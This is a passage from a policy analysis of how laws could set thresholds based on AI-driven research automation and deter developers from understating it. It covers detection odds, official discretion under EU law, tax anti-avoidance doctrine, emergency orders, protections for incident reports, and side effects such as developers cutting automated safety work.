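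None of these sources has to reach 55% alone. If evaluators had a 40% chance of discovering a violation and employees independently had a 30% chance of reporting it, the combined chance would be 58% (1 − 0.6 × 0.7).

### Covering a company below the line

Official discretion can deter a company that lowers its figure without breaking a rule, which fines can't do. Suppose officials may impose the obligations on a company whatever it reports, and there is a 40% chance that they will do so if it reports just under the threshold of 50. Staying below the threshold then saves the company $240 million on average instead of $400 million. In the earlier model, with no fine, the company would profit from understating its figure up to a true value of about 65, instead of 70. If the chance were 90%, that limit would be about 56.

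Under *Article 52* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission has discretion to designate an AI model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the EU's computing threshold. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but it must demonstrate this.

The power may be of little use against automated research. The first criteria in the Act's list, as copied in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, are the number of parameters, the training data, the computing used and the kinds of input and output. These don't measure the work a model does for its developer. The definition of a general-purpose model, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer could argue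 that this exempts an internal model that does its research.

The Digital Markets Act gives the European Commission a similar power over companies below the Act's thresholds, after a market investigation. According to Bruegel's *Difficulty designating gatekeepers under EU Digital Markets Act*, a company must notify the Commission within two months of reaching the thresholds, and may argue at that point that it isn't a gatekeeper.

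Such arguments can take months to settle. X, the social network, notified the Commission on 4 March 2024, and the Commission decided on 16 October not to designate it as a gatekeeper, as Agence Europe's *EU finally decides not to designate X as ‘gatekeeper’ under DMA* reports. With a seven-month delay, a developer might release one or more new models before any duties applied. An automation trigger could prevent this by imposing light duties, such as keeping logs, while officials considered the objection.

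Another model is the general anti-avoidance rule in tax law, which lets authorities disregard arrangements that follow the letter of the law but serve little purpose except to reduce tax. In 2010 the United States wrote a related principle, the economic substance doctrine, into its tax code. Where it applies, a transaction counts only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than reducing that tax. The penalty is 20% of the unpaid tax if the taxpayer disclosed the relevant facts, and 40% if not.

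A similar test would catch a developer that moved its agents to a new contractor with the same staff, chips and projects, but not one that gave real decisions back to its researchers, because that would change the research itself. Purpose would be as hard to prove as it is under the Digital Markets Act's ban on splitting services. The lower penalty for disclosure may therefore be the most useful part to copy, as it gives developers a reason to tell the regulator about doubtful arrangements in advance.

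### Emergency powers

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders give officials the most discretion. The U.S. House of Representatives text would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend internal use of a model as well as its release. A developer couldn't avoid such an order by reporting a low automation figure, because the order depends on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

Yet the power wouldn't replace an automation trigger. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, so very fast research would not be enough. The power also covers only models above the bill's computing threshold, which excludes most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

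The bill puts several limits on the Secretary. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding. A developer that asks for a hearing within 10 days must get a decision within 30 days of asking, and the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order. Courts can review a final order, but until one is issued they can block a provisional order only on constitutional grounds.

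### The case for fixed rules

Official discretion makes planning harder, much as secret rules do, because even a company far below the legal threshold has to plan for the possibility of being designated. Some companies might hold back useful research or spend heavily on lawyers and lobbyists to stay in officials' favour.

Officials could also misuse their discretion for political ends. An administration could designate a company that had criticised it and spare a friendlier rival with the same level of automation. One of IFP's criteria for policy on automated research is avoiding "a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused". The FRONTIER Act addresses this concern by making its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That might prevent improvised measures such as the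 export-control order against Anthropic in June, but only if the government cited imminent risk as a substantial reason for them.

Vague standards also lead to inconsistent decisions and litigation. Wolters Kluwer's *A Game of Hide and Seek* calls the Commission's treatment of companies' objections under the Digital Markets Act irregular. The Commission rejected most qualitative arguments but accepted them for the email services Gmail and Outlook.com. Wolters Kluwer's *The Requisite Legal Standard of the DMA's Designation Process* adds that the Commission separated services by their "purpose" without a workable way to measure it. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty deciding whether a project's purpose was research.

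But fixed rules go out of date. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass the EU's computing threshold, which dates from 2023, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a fixed threshold but give officials a narrow power to designate companies below it. Officials would have to publish their criteria and evidence, and each designation would expire unless renewed. This would give up some deterrence, but a company below the threshold that wasn't manipulating its figures could be fairly confident that the law wouldn't apply to it.

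### Reports that can't be used against the reporter

A law can also discourage avoidance by reducing the legal risk of honest reporting. The incident reporting bill bars courts and agencies from using a developer's report as evidence against that developer. It also bars federal, state and local governments from using the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action. American aviation has a comparable system, in which pilots report mistakes to NASA and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish them, except in cases such as accidents and crimes.

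This protection encourages candour, but it makes the report less useful as a legal trigger. Suppose a second law imposed a 60-day wait on highly automated developers. If a company reported that its agents now ran most of its research, officials might be unable to use that report to impose the wait.

The bill's exceptions let the government use the information to enforce the reporting duty itself, and to respond to or prevent risks to national security or public safety. Officials could argue that the second exception allows a compulsory wait, but such a broad reading would remove much of the protection. The bill also preserves liability based on information obtained independently of the report. A law could build on this by letting a report prompt an inspection and basing the obligations only on what the inspectors measured. Developers would then have somewhat less reason to be candid, because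 a report would still lead to an inspection.

### Cheaper and later obligations

Cutting the cost of the obligations from $400 million to $40 million would reduce the chance of detection needed to deter violations of the incident reporting bill from 55% to about 5.5%. Even the FRONTIER Act's ordinary fines would be enough if the chance of detection were 11%. But cheap duties may do little to reduce the danger. Keeping logs and notifying the government are cheap and informative, so they suit a low threshold, while a compulsory slowdown needs much stronger enforcement.

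In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O’Keefe and Frazier (2026), one of whom generally favours AI regulation more than the other, propose delaying some duties until AI can do most of the work of complying. Their example is a law on exporting models that could help someone engineer a pathogen. It would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated tool could identify the covered models. The tool would have to have false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1%, cost at most $10,000 per evaluation, and be available to every company on fair terms.

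Compliance can be expensive. The bank HSBC estimated that it spent $750 million to $800 million a year complying with rules against financial crime, according to O'Keefe and Frazier. Automation might reduce such costs. For a trigger based on research automation, a tool might read a developer's cluster logs and calculate how much of the research AI had done. But automation can't shorten a required wait, such as a 60-day pause, and the delay may be most of what a leading developer wants to avoid.

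O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the law could take effect too late if dangerous capabilities arrive before the compliance tools. They expect the prospect of a market to encourage companies to build the tools, which is plausible for independent software firms. But a leading AI developer would have the opposite incentive, because it could postpone its own obligations by holding back a good tool. Setting a latest date for the law to take effect would limit this delay.

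They also suggest rewarding companies that use approved tools, for instance by inspecting them less often or presuming that they have complied. A company that gave the tool incomplete or misleading information would lose the benefit. Regulators would still need some random inspections, since otherwise they might never learn that a company had given the tool only half of the logs.

Governments could offset the cost of the obligations with support, such as computing for safety research. If a company that crossed the threshold received computing worth $100 million to it, its net cost of crossing would fall from $400 million to $300 million. But the company might use the grant for safety work it had already planned and switch its own chips to making models more capable. The government could reduce this problem by supporting only work beyond what the company did the year before, or by giving the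 computing to independent researchers. Independent researchers might do more for safety, but funding them would not lower the company's cost of crossing the threshold.

### Side effects

If a high measurement of research automation triggered a long delay, developers might drop every measurement that the law didn't require. The public has learned a good deal about automated research from Anthropic's staff surveys and capability tests, which also help the company manage its own risks. Such a trigger would hurt the most careful companies most, because they would have the most evidence against themselves. IFP wants policies to avoid systematically disadvantaging cautious companies. To keep developers measuring, a law could require a minimum set of measurements and presume that any developer without them was over the threshold.

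A trigger could also lead developers to keep people in token roles, such as approving results they have no time to check. Some of those people might otherwise investigate the few results that look dangerous.

The most worrying side effect is that developers might cut automated safety work first. Suppose AI does 600 of a developer's 1,000 units of research, including 210 units of safety research, and the threshold is 50%. If the developer abandons 201 of the safety units, AI's share falls to 399 out of 799, just under the threshold. Cutting the same amount of automated capability research would lower the share equally but put the developer further behind its rivals. The trigger would then work against IFP's proposal to move resources towards making automated research safer.

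Leaving safety research out of the calculation would remove the reason to cut it. The developer in the example would have an automated share of 390 out of 790, or 49%, whether or not it kept the safety work. But a developer slightly above the threshold could then get below it by labelling capability research as safety research. An outside examiner would have to check the label, perhaps by asking whether the company shares the results with other developers and whether the work also makes its next model more capable.
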